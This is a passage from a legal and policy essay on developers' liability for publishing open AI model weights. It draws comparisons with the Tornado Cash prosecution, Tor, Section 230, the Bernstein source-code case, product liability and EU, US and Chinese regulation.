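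Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. According to the DeFi Education Fund (2026), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, his lawyers argue that "a failure to prevent a bad act" is different from agreeing to help with it. They have also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music. *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (The Block, 2026) reports that the judge had not ruled by late August, when she set a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

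### A legal test based on control

Members of Congress have proposed clearer protections for developers like Storm. The *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* would exempt "non-controlling" developers from money transmission rules. *Lummis, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Blockchain Developers*, from Senator Lummis's office, describes these as people who build or maintain the software but have no legal right or independent ability to carry out users' transactions. A second bill addresses the criminal law under which Storm was convicted and would more clearly separate writing code from running a financial business, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Code Is Not a Crime Moment* (2026).

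Coin Center's *The BRCA Is Ready to Become Law* notes that the exemption covers only money transmitting and that its text is now also part of a larger Senate cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act. The exemption alone would therefore not resolve the laundering and sanctions charges that Storm still faces. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance the bill in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that the vote was 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending in late October.

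Basing liability on control makes sense for money, because someone who can't touch customers' funds can't steal or withhold them, and most rules for financial businesses exist to prevent that. It would work badly for AI. A company that hosts its model would bear the legal risk because it can refuse requests and close accounts, while a company that published the same weights would not, because it would have no control over users. This would reward developers for giving up the power to correct mistakes.

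The Dutch approach avoids this by judging developers on what they could have done before giving up control. For an AI model, that might mean filtering the training data or testing a version with the safeguards removed. But taken literally, this approach could also criminalize any tool whose designers chose privacy over surveillance.

### Why intermediary protection fits weights badly

The laws that protect relay operators rest on the idea that someone else supplied the content. A relay passes on a message unchanged, whereas a model produces new text or images shaped by the training data and methods its developer chose. In *Seaver*, a stranger had written the drug listing. If a model had instead generated instructions for obtaining the drug, its developer could not say that the words came entirely from someone else.

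Section 230 does not protect a party that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated material might fall outside the law's protection for this reason. A developer could answer that the user's prompt, and perhaps someone else's fine-tuning, did more to determine the output. This argument about shared authorship might persuade a court in some cases, but a Tor relay operator never needs to make it.

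When someone runs a downloaded model at home, the developer isn't providing an online service, so it may not be able to claim conduit protection. However, it is less directly involved in the offence than a company that answered the request on its own servers.

Sites that host weights fit the existing rules better, because other people upload the files. In Europe, such a site can keep its protection from liability if it removes illegal files promptly once it knows about them. In China, courts in Hangzhou found that a platform had contributed to copyright infringement by letting users upload and use small add-on models that reproduced the television character Ultraman.

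Developers who release model weights can probably rely more on the ordinary law about helping others commit crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that terrorists were among their users. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by dealers. Knowing in general that some customers will commit crimes is usually not enough to make a company liable, and a developer that publishes a general-purpose model typically knows no more than that. This defense would be much weaker for someone who trains a model to depict a known abuse victim.

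### Whether weights are speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. US export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed a government licence to publish the program's source code, the form of a program that people write and read. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a district judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that officials had nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a licence.

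The case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The judges had also expressly left open whether their reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people rarely read.

Weights resemble object code in that nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn the developer's ideas. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine them and repeat their experiments, which is a way of communicating results. A scientific paper explaining how to train the model would have a much stronger claim to protection than the weights themselves.

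Even if weights are speech, the government could probably regulate some of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The same reasoning could support a law against publishing models that can carry out cyberattacks, but not a law against models that criticise the government.

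Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts have long required such protections when officials license films or publications. The officials must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal and bear the burden of proof. These conditions would reduce the risk of officials using safety licences for political ends, although a judge might struggle to assess a dangerous capability in a few days.

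### Negligence and defective products

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A criminal's decision to misuse the product can break that causal link, but often doesn't if the misuse was easy to foresee. AI companies that publish risk assessments describing the misuse in detail will find it harder to deny that it was foreseeable. A licence that forbids criminal use doesn't by itself defeat the victim's claim, because the victim never agreed to it.

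Proof is a more practical obstacle, because victims often can't tell which model a criminal used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug decades earlier could not identify which company had made it. California's highest court let them recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Nobody has comparable market-share records for open-weight models.

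American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's ideas, but suggested it might treat software that failed to work as designed differently. In 2025 a Florida judge allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design. The company hosted the service, so it could have changed the app after release. A publisher of open weights falls between the book publisher and the chatbot company, because a model is more active than a book but the publisher can't repair copies that others have downloaded.

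The EU has gone further with a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and medically recognised psychological harm. A company that lost money to ransomware could not use the directive, but someone made ill by a deepfake might be able to if they could prove that the model was defective. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. That should protect a university laboratory, but it is much less clear whether it protects a large company that publishes weights for free in order to sell related services.

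Liability also deters less well when the possible loss is very large. Suppose a company worth $2 billion publishes a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $2 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow this difference only up to the amount insurers could pay.

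### What the law allows in late 2026

In the EU, developers do not need official permission to publish a capable model's weights. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from most of the documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and share them. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

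The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can't remove copies people have already downloaded, so the Act gives the Commission more authority over open models than it can use in practice.

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also take on legal duties for it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it will usually avoid these duties but is still subject to criminal law.

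The United States has no general federal law on publishing weights. The Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025 but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Trump's July 2025 AI plan encouraged open models. The government used export controls against two closed Anthropic models in June 2026, but long-standing export rules exclude most software that anyone can obtain freely. A developer may face fewer restrictions after publishing a model's weights than while keeping them on its own servers, as with the control test for cryptocurrency.

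States have filled part of the gap. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law bans open weights, and developers can report only the incidents they learn about. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

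Chinese regulation focuses on services for the public. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot in mainland China is responsible for its output as if the company had produced it, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The rules do not apply to research and development that isn't offered to the Chinese public. A company can therefore face strict controls on its chatbot in Beijing while publishing the underlying weights for people abroad. This matters outside China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

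### Bans, licences and how to enforce them

The narrowest proposals target models made for crime. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to outlaw AI tools made or adapted to produce CSAM, with up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying them. Such a law covers the modified models that offenders share on forums, but not general-purpose image models, even if offenders can misuse them without modification. Police can enforce it with their existing methods because a file on a suspect's computer is evidence in itself.

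Licensing would apply before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme, and fining those that released a model without complying at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing would also cover open and closed models. The government could enforce these plans against large American companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Training a leading model also takes so much computing power that a government could learn of many projects by requiring data centres to report large customers.

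Foreign developers are harder to reach. Another Hawley bill, from January 2025, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, and critics warned that its wording could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. To enforce such a ban against individuals, police would need to know what people keep on their own computers. That would require the kind of surveillance Tor exists to prevent, and it would mostly catch people who had no reason to hide.

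A government could more easily order hosting sites to delete the weights and cloud companies not to run them. Businesses would largely obey, so a ban would sharply reduce lawful use, including use by defenders. Criminals could still get the weights from a foreign site or a friend's hard drive. Russia's experience with Tor understates the problem, because Tor users there have to get around the block each time they connect, while a person evading a ban on weights needs only one download.
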